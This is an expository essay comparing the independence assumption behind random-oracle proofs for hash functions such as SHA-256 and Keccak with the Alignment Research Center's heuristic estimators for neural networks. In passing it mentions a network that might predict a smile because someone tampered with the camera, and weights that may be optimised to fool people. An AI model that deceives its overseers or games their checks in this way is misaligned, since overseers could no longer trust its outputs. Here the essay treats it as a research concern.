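# Engineered pseudorandomness in hash functions versus learned structure in trained networks

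## Hash functions, random oracles and the presumption of independence

Treating the parts of a complicated computation as statistically independent often makes it easy to analyse. Cryptographers do this with hash functions, the short scrambling programs used in digital signatures and much else in computer security. They prove a scheme secure as if its hash function were a random function, then run the scheme with the real program. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, hope to analyse neural networks similarly. They would treat the quantities inside a network as independent until someone points out a connection between them, and use the resulting estimates to predict the network's behaviour.

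### Hash functions

A hash function takes a string of bits of any length and returns a string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a widely used US government standard, returns 256 bits. The function is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same digest. It is also public, so anyone can read the program and run it in a fraction of a second. Software uses digests as fingerprints. Someone who signs a contract electronically usually signs its digest, so a forger who could produce two contracts with the same digest could get a signature on one and attach it to the other.

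Cryptographers therefore require that no feasible computation find two inputs with the same digest, or an input that yields a digest chosen in advance. In practice they expect much more. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, listed some expectations for a restricted version of MD5, a hash function of the time with a 128-bit output. For example, it should be hard to find an input that equals its own digest, or one whose digest contains more than 120 ones. They knew of no formal definition that captures a large share of these properties, and were not sure that anyone could find one.

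A function picked at random would almost certainly have all of these properties, which is why people describe good digests as pseudorandom. A fixed rule produces them, but no feasible computation can distinguish them from random strings as long as part of the input stays secret. Anyone who knows the whole input can recompute the digest and compare.

### The random oracle model

A truly random function is too large to use in practice. A function from 256-bit strings to 256-bit strings assigns a digest to each of 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so writing down a randomly chosen one takes 256 × 2²⁵⁶ bits, far more than any computer could store. Bellare and Rogaway proposed using a random function in the proof and a hash function in the actual system. Their proofs assume a random oracle, an imaginary function R that everyone, including attackers, can query, with every bit of R(x) chosen uniformly and independently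 for every string x. The oracle works like a clerk who tosses coins the first time anyone submits a string, records the result, and gives the same result whenever that string is submitted again.

The random oracle model is the practice of proving a scheme secure in this imaginary setting, and it has four steps:

1. Define the security goal for a world in which all parties share the oracle.
2. Devise an efficient protocol for that world.
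3. Prove that the protocol meets the goal.
4. Replace every call to the oracle with a computation of a concrete hash function h.

The first three steps are ordinary mathematics, but the last is, in Bellare and Rogaway's words, "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience". They point out that h cannot be like a random function, because it has a short description. Because it is easy to contrive protocols that are secure with the oracle and fail with h, they also require the protocol to be "independent" of h, a condition they leave informal.

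One of their encryption schemes shows what the oracle contributes to a proof. It uses a random oracle G and a trapdoor permutation f, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can undo. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random r and sends f(r) together with G(r) ⊕ x. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which flips each bit of x where the matching bit of G(r) is 1. The recipient uses the secret key to recover r from f(r), computes G(r), and flips the same bits back.

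Suppose an attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and can tell which it was with probability 1/2 + λ. If she never submits r to the oracle, G(r) is uniformly random to her, and masking either message with it gives a uniformly random string, so she guesses right with probability exactly 1/2. She must therefore submit r with probability at least λ. Anyone who runs her attack and reads her oracle queries can test each query q by checking whether f(q) equals f(r), and so can recover r without the secret key with probability at least λ. By assumption, nobody can invert f this way except with negligible probability, so λ is negligible too.

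The proof uses the random oracle to infer "she has no information about G(r)" from "she never submitted r". With a real hash function, r and a public program completely determine G(r), and we can't rule out in advance that someone could work out a few bits of G(r) from f(r) without computing the hash function. The proof assumes this is impossible. The assumption has mostly held up in everyday cryptography, although cryptographers have since constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every concrete hash function.

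### Neural networks

A neural network is also a fixed numerical program once its training ends, but nobody writes its details. Its simple units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Before training, software sets the weights to independent random numbers, typically drawn from a bell curve. This step is called initialization, and a network still in that state is called a random network.

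Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight w, the software computes how the loss L would change if w moved slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L, replacing w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Many such steps produce a trained network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that modern AI systems have trillions of weights and describes large language models as "grown, not built".

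### The independence default

Assumptions of independence are common well outside cryptography, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to isolate the rule behind many of them. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that studies the theory of AI alignment. Suppose that an analyst has estimates for the averages of two quantities, E[X] and E[Y], and no information about how X and Y are related. The rule is to estimate the average of their product as

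E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The paper calls this rule the presumption of independence; a shorter name is the independence default. The paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in essentially this form in 2012.

The default is defeasible, meaning that it holds until somebody finds a reason to think that X and Y are related. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes two apart. Known corrections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise that figure by about 30%. Assuming independence for x and x + 1 also gives about N/(ln N)² pairs, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Structure means any regularity, such as this one, that makes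 the default give a wrong estimate.

The estimate itself gives no warning of an error like this, because its probabilities cover only chance and leave out the possibility that someone will later notice structure. Christiano and colleagues give an example from Fermat's last theorem. The default assigns probability 1 to the claim that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. But a non-obvious identity generates new solutions from old ones, and every large solution must arise from smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small solutions, the estimate drops from 1 to 0. They regard this case as unusual. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the default also predicts that solutions exist, but that they are very sparse. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988.

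ARC wants to turn this style of reasoning into an algorithm, which it calls a heuristic estimator. A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and establishes the statement only if the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, always returns a best guess, and revises the guess as more arguments come in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimator guesses 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, and once all twenty digits are proved, the guess equals the true value, 78.

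For larger computations, the arguments can be advice about which correlations to track. The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have, and its authors knew of none that had them all.

### Will any input to SHA-256 give all zeros?

The 2022 paper also applies the default to a hash function, SHA-256. The question is whether any 256-bit string has a digest of 256 zeros. The answer is a definite yes or no, but there are far too many strings to try. The paper's estimate uses the default three times.

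The first use is inside the program, a long sequence of simple operations on bits. If we treat the input bits as uniformly random and assume that the inputs to each operation are independent, we can calculate the probability that each intermediate bit is 1. For example, the XOR of an unbiased bit and an independent bit that is 1 with probability p is itself 1 with probability ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½, whatever the value of p. Continuing this way through the whole program, we estimate that essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random and each output bit is unbiased.

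Next, assume that the 256 output bits are independent of one another. The probability that a given input hashes to all zeros is then (1/2)²⁵⁶, or 2⁻²⁵⁶. Finally, assume that the digests of different inputs are independent. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the probability that at least one of them hashes to all zeros is

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The answer depends heavily on that last assumption. If SHA-256 mapped 256-bit inputs to 256-bit digests one to one, some input would give all zeros, and the answer would be 100%. The chance for a random input would still be exactly 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a single overlooked regularity can make one estimate wrong without affecting another.

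Christiano and colleagues remark that it is easy to find arguments that shift the 63% estimate by something like 2⁻²⁵⁶, but that a revision as large as 2⁻¹²⁸ would be "a major development in cryptanalysis". Anyone can hash one string, see that the digest is not all zeros, and so remove one of the 2²⁵⁶ chances. Shifting the estimate by 2⁻¹²⁸ in this way would take more than 2¹²⁸ hashes, which is out of reach. An argument that did so with far less computation would have to exploit structure in SHA-256 that published attacks have not exposed. There is no proof that such structure is absent, so confidence in the estimate comes largely from the failure of skilled people to find it.

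The same bit-by-bit procedure can fail on a circuit small enough to check by hand. The 2022 paper gives one with three input bits, in which two AND gates feed a final XOR gate. The default assigns each AND gate a probability of 3/8 of being 1, so the output's probability is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because only two of the eight possible inputs produce a 1. The AND gates share an input, so they tend to agree, and XOR gives 1 only when they differ. SHA-256 also reuses intermediate values constantly, so reuse alone cannot explain where the default fails. It also matters whether the resulting correlations affect the output in a way that is relevant to the question being asked.

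### What the Alignment Research Center wants from such estimates

Developers learn how a network behaves mainly by running it on many examples. Christiano and colleagues argue that this works poorly for rare failures, for inputs unlike the ones tested, and for cases where a network gives the expected answer for an unexpected reason. For example, a network might predict that a camera will show a smiling person because there will be one in the room, or because someone will have tampered with the camera, and its outputs could look the same in both cases.

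Formal proof would be the most reassuring alternative, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers it unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to bound every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and that it is generally hard to prove that structure is absent. ARC proposes to assume no structure by default and to revise the estimate as people or algorithms point structure out. For example, if a circuit computes a cryptographic hash function, ARC does not expect to do better than to treat its output as random.

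ARC's more recent aim is to predict a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computation. Its method is mechanistic estimation, which deduces the estimate from the weights instead of extrapolating from sampled outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes around three million samples, while waiting to observe a catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸. This shortcut works only if the conditions really are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

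Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, set out the larger plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC would find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to define a better loss. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely, and that finding explanations for what networks do is tractable, to which he gives less than even odds.

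ARC has beaten sampling on wide random networks, but *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks as a key challenge and suggests that estimators will probably need access to the training process to identify the relevant structure. People have treated hash functions as random for decades, mostly without problems, which is encouraging for treating trained networks as random by default. But that default may be much more fragile for a trained network than for SHA-256, because designers build hash functions to have no usable structure, while gradient descent lowers the loss by making the parts of a network depend on one another.

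## What makes an independence assumption fragile

"Independence" can mean several relations of different strength, and an estimate that is safe under one can be badly wrong under another. We need to distinguish these relations before we can define fragility and compare how fragile the default is on a trained network and on SHA-256.

### Kinds of independence

The strongest relation is full independence, which textbooks call mutual independence. *Probability in Computing* (Januario and Raskhodnikova, 2023) defines three events as mutually independent if the probability that any two happen together equals the product of their separate probabilities, and the same holds for all three. Pairwise independence requires only the condition on pairs.

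Two tosses of a fair coin can be written as bits X and Y, with a third bit Z = X ⊕ Y that is 1 when the tosses differ. Learning one of the three bits reveals nothing about either of the others, so every pair is independent. But any two of the bits determine the third. If the three were fully independent, they would all equal 1 one time in eight, but this never happens because Z is 0 whenever X and Y are both 1. So an analyst could test every pair of quantities in a system, find no connection, and still get a question about three of them completely wrong.

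Zero correlation is weaker still. It means only that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which is all that a single use of the default requires. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². Then E[XY] = E[X³] = 0 and E[X] = 0, so the default gives the correct value of E[XY] even though X determines Y. But it estimates E[X²Y] as 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, when the true value is 2/3. Zero correlation implies independence for a pair of bits, but not for the real-valued quantities inside a neural network.

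Pseudorandomness concerns what a feasible computation could detect. Take a program that stretches a secret 128-bit key into 256 output bits. At most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings can appear, so the output bits are far from independent. If the output is pseudorandom, though, any efficiently computable statistic will have almost exactly the average it would have if the bits were independent. Pseudorandomness gives no such guarantee for questions that no feasible test could settle, such as whether some key produces 256 zeros. Conversely, the three bits in the coin example are pairwise independent but not pseudorandom, since anyone can check whether Z = X ⊕ Y.

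The last condition is only that the analyst knows of no connection between the quantities. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, calls such quantities subjectively uncorrelated, meaning that a smart gambler with limited computing power would see no reason to bet on a link between them. One of its examples pairs the result of an election with whether the trillionth digit of π is even. That digit has a fixed value, so the zero correlation describes the gambler's bets and not the digit. The independence default requires only this last condition, which guarantees none of the others.

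### Four questions about a default

The fragility of an independence default, for a given question, depends on four things:

1. How large is the error when the default fails?
2. How likely is an overlooked connection to bear on the quantity in question?
3. Would anyone notice the failure?
4. Does naming the connection repair the estimate?

Four examples from Christiano and colleagues that came up earlier are a good place to try these questions out.

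| Question | Default estimate | Better answer | What the default overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the three-input circuit output 1? | 30/64 | 2/8 | Its two AND gates share an input |
| For how many x up to N are x and x + 2 both prime? | N/(ln N)² | About 30% more | Divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on links the two numbers |
| For how many x up to N are x and x + 1 both prime? | N/(ln N)² | 1 | One of any two neighbours is even |
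| Does a³ + b³ = c³ have a solution in positive whole numbers? | Yes, with probability 1 | No | Every large solution comes from smaller ones |

The two prime questions get the same default estimate, about 5,200 pairs when N is a million. But there is only one pair of neighbouring primes, 2 and 3.

The standard correction shows how the cases x and x + 2 and x and x + 1 differ. For each prime p, it compares how often p divides neither number with the (1 − 1/p)² that independence predicts. For x and x + 2, an odd prime p can divide either number but never both, so the true frequency is 1 − 2/p. With p = 3 that is 1/3 instead of 4/9, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. With p = 5 the factor is 15/16, and it approaches 1 as p grows. For p = 2, both numbers are odd half the time, while independence predicts a quarter, so the estimate doubles. All the factors together multiply the estimate by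 about 1.32. For x and x + 1, the two numbers are never both odd, so the factor for p = 2 is zero, which makes the whole estimate zero.

Here, accounting for the connection corrects the estimate, as long as the analyst accounts for enough of it. Someone who noticed only that x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd would double the estimate, taking it from about 24% too low to about 50% too high. Christiano and colleagues accept that true arguments can make an estimate worse. In their simplest example, A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has made the guess worse. Someone who chooses which true arguments to present can usually exploit this to mislead.

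In the circuit, whether assuming independence causes an error depends on the quantity being estimated. If each AND gate is 1 with probability 3/8, both must be 1 a quarter of the time to produce the true output, but assuming independence gives 9/64. The average number of gates equal to 1, however, is 3/8 + 3/8 = 3/4 whether or not they share an input, because averages add regardless of correlation.

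A connection can also matter for one feature of an answer and not for another. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls moving at random on a frictionless pool table, all starting on the left half, and ask for the probability that most are on the left after 20 seconds. Treating the balls as independent gives almost exactly 50%, with a leftward bias that shrinks exponentially over time. But if all 15 start out moving almost parallel to the dividing line, they can stay on the left without ever colliding. The chance of this shrinks only like 1/t¹⁵, so after a long time t it accounts for most of the bias. Assuming independence therefore gives an excellent estimate of the probability but underestimates the bias by a factor that grows without limit.

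Some failures are also easier to notice than others. Anyone can check the circuit by running it on all eight inputs. For a³ + b³ = c³, the default predicts only about three solutions with a and b up to a million. A search that far finds none, but the default gives that outcome a probability of about 5%. Even a large search therefore gives the analyst only mild reason to doubt the estimate, although the equation has no solutions in positive integers.

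A series of small corrections doesn't provide much reassurance either. Under the default independence assumption, a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a 2.8% chance of having a solution. Checking a = 6 by hand lowers this to 2.3%, and discounting multiples of smaller solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Allowing for where the powers fall within the range raises it to 1.7%, and allowing for remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. For cubes, the correction for multiples cuts the expected number of solutions by about 40%, but finding that correction does not help reveal the much less obvious identity that cuts the number to zero.

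An independence assumption can also fail without the estimator detecting it. The Alignment Research Center researcher considers a function that is +1 on numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 on the rest, and asks for its average over the numbers below 2³⁰. A sampling estimator computes some of the values and averages them. The alternative assumes that the values average zero and are independent, adds up the computed values, and divides by 2³⁰. If a thousand computed values all came out as +1, the sampling estimate would be 1, while the other would move from 0 to about one millionth. Because the second estimator doesn't extrapolate from samples, someone has to compare its estimate with actual outcomes separately.

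### The argument that networks are the more fragile case

The case for expecting more trouble with networks than with hash functions can be set out in four premises:

1. An independence default deserves trust only where something makes relevant correlations unlikely.
2. For hash functions, deliberate design and years of public attack do this.
3. For trained networks nothing does, and training creates correlations.
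4. Those correlations bear on the quantities that researchers want to estimate.

If all four are true, the default is more fragile for trained networks than for hash functions.

### Does a default need a reason behind it?

The first premise applies beyond computers, and some of the best evidence for it comes from a murder trial. In 1999 a British court convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of killing her two infants. A medical witness had squared an estimated rate of cot death in families like hers, 1 in 8,543, to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid. Independence within families "would need to be justified empirically", and nobody had justified it that way. Unknown genetic or environmental causes could make a second death in the same family much more likely, so the error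 almost certainly counted against the defendant. Clark won her second appeal in 2003, mainly because of medical evidence that was not considered at her trial.

The size of the error is harder to pin down, and people who agree that independence is a bad assumption can still disagree about what should replace it. Plus Magazine put the probability of a double cot death at about 1 in 130,000, by multiplying a rate of 1 in 1,303 for a first death by 1 in 100 for a second. This is not directly comparable with the witness's figure, which started from a lower rate for affluent, non-smoking families. Squaring 1 in 1,303 gives about 1 in 1.7 million, so on the magazine's numbers, assuming independence understates the probability by a factor of about 13. Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder*, argued that the statisticians' own advice on such cases was mistaken at every step. One of his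 points is that doctors diagnose cot death when they fail to find another cause, so the recorded cases probably include some hidden homicides.

Nobody in the Clark case offered a reason for assuming independence, but engineers who build fault-tolerant software did have one. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption. According to a summary in University of Washington course notes, it is probably false, because independent teams working from the same specification often make similar errors. Keeping teams apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but they can still find the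 same parts of the job difficult. A reason for expecting independence has to address the connections that could actually arise.

In software of this kind, a failure of the independence assumption can also be hard to notice. If each of two versions fails on one input in 10,000, then under independence both should fail on one input in 100 million, and checking that figure directly would take hundreds of millions of runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. They also thought the informal arguments for it were too weak to make it an axiom.

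Christiano and colleagues reply that we have to make some best guess anyway. An analyst estimating the probability of A and B together, with no reason to expect a positive correlation over a negative one, can hardly do better than to multiply their individual probabilities. This seems right to me, at least for guessing.

But a best guess can still be too unreliable to use. A court can refuse to hear the figure, and a regulator can ask for more testing. The analyst also often has more reason to suspect an error in one direction than in the other, as with cot deaths and software failures, where shared causes make both events more likely to happen together.

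The reply weakens further once the analyst knows some of the connections. Christiano and colleagues give an example with five quantities, y₁ to y₅, each with variance 1, where neighbours have covariance 0.9 and nobody has computed the other covariances. Setting the unknown covariances to zero gives y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ a variance of 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. A better guess is that covariance shrinks with distance, to 0.81 for quantities two apart, 0.729 for three apart and so on, which gives a variance of about 1. So even when the analyst has to guess, independence is not always the best guess, and Christiano and colleagues know of no general rule for what to guess instead.

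ARC's researcher concedes that an estimate built on independence assumptions "could have terrible performance", but claims that whenever it does, some argument would repair the estimate if supplied as advice. Accuracy then depends on finding that argument, which can take a long time. Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1, and Christiano and colleagues believe that many decades passed before anyone recognised the reason. ARC also admits that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and feeding it to an estimator.

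The best evidence against the first premise comes from number theory, where assuming independence works well even though nobody designed the primes to be uncorrelated. From a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing argument based on this assumption for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, and it counts conjectures that such arguments support, not predictions that turned out to be true. Still, mathematicians have long experience of where whole numbers tend to have hidden structure, and a good record on similar questions is a reason to trust the assumption even without a mechanism that explains the record.

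Such a record may not carry over to a different kind of object. The paper also estimates the total weight of all round trips that visit every point of a graph once, where a graph is a set of points joined by weighted arrows. A round trip uses exactly one arrow out of each point and one into each point, and the estimate treats these two conditions as independent when arrows are drawn at random in proportion to their weights. This beats the simpler methods on many kinds of graph, but it does much worse than the crudest method when a few arrows have most of the weight, because drawing the same heavy arrow twice breaks both conditions at once. Correcting for repeated arrows largely fixes the problem.

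The first premise is therefore too strict a rule for when to guess, but it is about right for when to rely on a guess without checking it. The "something" that justifies this reliance can be a mechanism that keeps the quantities independent, a serious search that found no connection between them, or a good record for such guesses on the same kind of object and question.

### What would bear on the other premises

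For hash functions, the relevant evidence is how designers choose the operations and what public attackers have tried and found. The second premise would look weaker if functions that had survived years of attack later failed in ordinary use, or if failures came from weaknesses that attackers had not thought to test for.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* notes that in a random network of width n, the covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n, so greater width keeps correlations small. The third premise is that training removes this protection and puts nothing in its place. Researchers could test that by measuring correlations in the same network before and after training, and by checking whether part of the trained weights still behaves as if it were random. ARC's researcher is wary of trained weights because gradient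 descent has heavily optimised them to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised the statistics of the outside world in that way, so he is content to use samples to learn about a model's inputs, but not about its behaviour.

Establishing the fourth premise requires comparing independence-based estimates with measured values for several quantities in the same trained network. Strong correlations in the network would not be enough, because a correlation can leave a particular quantity unchanged. For example, the correlation created by the shared input does not change the estimate of how many AND gates equal 1.

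Even if all four premises hold, they mostly concern how likely the default is to fail, and a default that fails often can still be easy to check. A few thousand samples will expose a large error in an estimate of a trained network's average output. But a hidden regularity in SHA-256 that changed the number of inputs with an all-zero digest could go unnoticed indefinitely, because nobody can count those inputs. For questions that sampling can answer, the default could therefore fail more often on networks than on hash functions but do less harm.

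## How hash functions are designed to remove usable structure

Keccak, the hash function behind the SHA-3 standard, is a useful example because its designers published a reason for nearly every design choice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) selected it in an open competition and specified it in *SHA-3 Standard* (2015). The designers aimed for two properties that Claude Shannon set out for ciphers in the 1940s: diffusion, which makes every output bit depend on many input bits, and confusion, which makes that dependence too complicated to describe with simple equations.

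### One round of Keccak

The core of SHA-3 is Keccak-f[1600], a permutation, meaning a one-to-one function from 1600-bit strings to 1600-bit strings. It arranges the 1600 bits, called the state, in a 5 × 5 × 64 block, so each bit has coordinates (x, y, z). Five bits that share y and z form a row, and five that share x and z form a column. A lane is the 64 bits that share x and y, and a slice is the 25 bits that share z. The permutation runs 24 rounds of five steps each. *The Keccak reference* (Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues, 2011) explains what each step is for.

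| Step | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | XORs each bit with the parities of two nearby columns | Changes hardly spread |
| ρ (rho) | Rotates each lane by its own fixed distance | Changes spread very slowly between slices |
| π (pi) | Moves the lanes to new (x, y) positions | Some patterns of changes repeat from round to round with high probability |
| χ (chi) | XORs each bit with a product of two other bits in its row | The whole permutation is linear |
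| ι (iota) | XORs a constant that varies by round into one lane | The rounds are identical, and symmetric states stay symmetric |

The parity of a column is the XOR of its five bits. In symbols, χ replaces each bit a[x] of a row with

a[x] ⊕ (1 ⊕ a[x+1]) · a[x+2],

counting x around the row, so that position 0 follows position 4.

The steps θ, ρ and π are linear, so each output bit is an XOR of input bits. If χ were linear too, every bit of a digest would be an XOR of message bits and constants. An attacker could then find a message with a chosen 256-bit digest by solving 256 linear equations in about a thousand unknowns, which a laptop can do in a moment. The product in χ blocks this attack, which more rounds of linear mixing could not do because a sequence of linear steps is still linear.

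But χ would be just as useless without the linear steps. It works inside rows of five bits, so each row of the output would depend on only five input bits no matter how often the program repeated χ, and an attacker could list all 32 possible values of those bits. The linear steps carry the products from one row into many others, where the next χ multiplies them again.

The ι step changes at most seven bits, but without it the all-zero state would stay all zero through all 24 rounds. More generally, the other four steps treat all 64 slices alike, so a state with 64 identical slices would keep them identical. There are 2²⁵ such states, and a random permutation would map any one of them to another with a probability of only about 2²⁵/2¹⁶⁰⁰. The constants used in ι break this symmetry. They also differ between rounds, which prevents slide attacks, in which an attacker compares a computation with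 a copy of itself shifted by one round. A short public rule generates the constants, which leaves little room to hide a trapdoor in them.

### How one flipped bit spreads

Cryptographers call the result they want the avalanche effect: flipping any one input bit should flip each output bit with probability about one half.

Suppose we flip the bit at x = y = z = 0 and leave the other 1,599 bits random. The flip changes the parity of its column, and θ passes that change to all five bits in each of two other columns, so 11 bits now differ. ρ rotates their lanes by different distances, which puts the 11 bits in 11 different slices, and π then moves them around within those slices. Each flipped bit is therefore the only one in its row when χ acts. It always changes the output at its own position, and it changes each of two others with probability one half, depending on the neighbouring bits. After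 one round, up to 33 bits differ, with an average of 22. Bertoni and colleagues give the maximum as 31, which is the count if χ acts directly after θ, without ρ and π in between.

In the second round, θ spreads each of those 22 or so flips to ten more bits. If we treat the flips as independent, about 370 of the 1600 bits differ after two rounds and about 800, or half, after three.

Attackers look for exceptions to this average behaviour. If two flipped bits lie in the same column, the column's parity does not change and θ does not spread them. Each flipped bit then has a 1/4 probability of passing through χ without affecting its neighbours. The most likely pattern of differences over two rounds relies on this exception and has probability 2⁻⁸. A stronger θ would have prevented this, but it would have required significantly more computation. The designers instead relied on ρ and π to move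 such a pair into different columns before the next θ. They chose π carefully because larger patterns can avoid being spread by θ twice in a row.

### How repetition shrinks correlations

An output bit can depend on every input bit and still be easy to guess. For example, χ flips a bit only when the next bit in the row is 0 and the one after it is 1, which happens a quarter of the time. An attacker who assumes χ leaves the bit unchanged is therefore right 75% of the time. The correlation, the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong, is 1/2.

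To get through several rounds, the attacker has to chain guesses like this one, and the combined guess is right when an even number of them are wrong. Mitsuru Matsui's piling-up lemma, which he published in the 1990s for attacking ciphers, gives the resulting correlation. Let B₁, …, Bₖ be independent bits, where Bᵢ is 1 if guess i is wrong, and let cᵢ be the correlation of guess i, so that Bᵢ is 0 with probability ½(1 + cᵢ). Then

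P(B₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Bₖ = 0) = ½(1 + c₁c₂…cₖ).

The XOR of two bits is 0 if both are 0 or both are 1. Adding the probabilities of these two cases gives ¼(1 + c₁)(1 + c₂) + ¼(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) = ½(1 + c₁c₂), and repeating the calculation extends the result to any number of bits.

If an attacker combines three guesses that are each right 75% of the time, the combined correlation is 1/8, so she is right 56.25% of the time. With ten guesses, the correlation falls to 1/1,024 and she is right 50.05% of the time. Detecting a correlation c takes roughly 1/c² samples, so she needs about a million samples for ten guesses and about 2⁸⁰ for forty.

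The lemma requires independent errors, but errors in χ can be dependent. Suppose the attacker guesses that χ leaves two neighbouring bits, a[x] and a[x+1], unchanged. Each guess is wrong a quarter of the time, so the lemma predicts that their XOR is right 62.5% of the time. But the guess about a[x] is wrong only when a[x+2] is 1, and the guess about a[x+1] is wrong only when a[x+2] is 0, so they are never both wrong. Exactly one is wrong half the time, which means the XOR is right only 50% of the time. The same dependence makes the XOR of the two output bits the opposite of the input bit a[x] 75% of the time, a correlation the attacker can use that is twice as strong as the one the lemma predicts for the pair.

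### The wide-trail argument

Designers want to guarantee that every route through the function involves many unlikely events. Joan Daemen, who later co-designed Keccak, found a way to do this with Vincent Rijmen for the encryption standard AES. AES is a cipher that scrambles a 128-bit block under a secret key, and anyone with the key can undo the scrambling. Hash designers use the same reasoning. Bertoni and colleagues describe Keccak-f as built like a cipher similar to AES, with simple round constants in place of the keys.

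AES arranges its block as a 4 × 4 square of bytes. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called an S-box, shifts the rows so that the four bytes of each column land in four different columns, mixes each column linearly, and XORs in a round key. To study how differences spread, an attacker encrypts two blocks with a known difference. A differential trail specifies the difference between the two computations at every round. An S-box is active if its two inputs differ. For an active S-box, any given input difference produces any given output difference with probability at most 4/256, or 2⁻⁶.

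Daemen and Rijmen chose the column mixing so that, if any of the bytes entering a column differ, at least five of the eight bytes entering and leaving it do. This guarantees 25 active S-boxes in any four rounds:

1. Take a column with a difference in the second round's mixing. If i differing bytes enter it and j leave it, then i + j ≥ 5.
2. The i bytes came from i different columns of the first round's mixing, and the j bytes go to j different columns of the third round's. The first and third mixings therefore have at least five columns with differences between them.
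3. At least five differing bytes enter or leave each of these columns, and each such byte is the output or input of an active S-box in one of the four rounds. No S-box gets counted twice, so at least 5 × 5 = 25 are active.

Multiplying the probabilities gives at most (2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰ for any four-round trail. Only 2¹²⁷ pairs of blocks have a given difference, so the expected number of pairs that follow the trail is at most 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. AES has at least ten rounds. The bound applies to a single trail, but many trails can start and end with the same differences, so their combined probability can be higher.

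Keccak has no equally neat theorem, because its θ step guarantees much less in the worst case. Its designers instead searched by computer for likely trails, and Keccak Team's *Strengths of Keccak* reports proven upper bounds on the probability of differential trails.

### The independence assumption inside the calculation

Multiplying 25 probabilities itself relies on the default assumption of independence. In 1991, Xuejia Lai, James Massey and Sean Murphy stated the exact conditions that would justify this assumption.

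They called a cipher a Markov cipher if the actual input to a round does not affect how likely each output difference is, once we know the input difference and average over a uniformly random round key. Writing X for the input and ΔX and ΔY for the differences entering and leaving the round, this means that

P(ΔY = β | ΔX = α, X = γ)

is the same for every γ. AES has this property because it XORs a key into the block before each layer of S-boxes. A uniformly random key byte makes the input to an S-box uniformly random, whatever byte arrived there. If the keys of different rounds are also independent of one another, each difference depends on earlier ones only through the difference just before it. The average probability of a trail over all keys is then exactly the product of its round probabilities.

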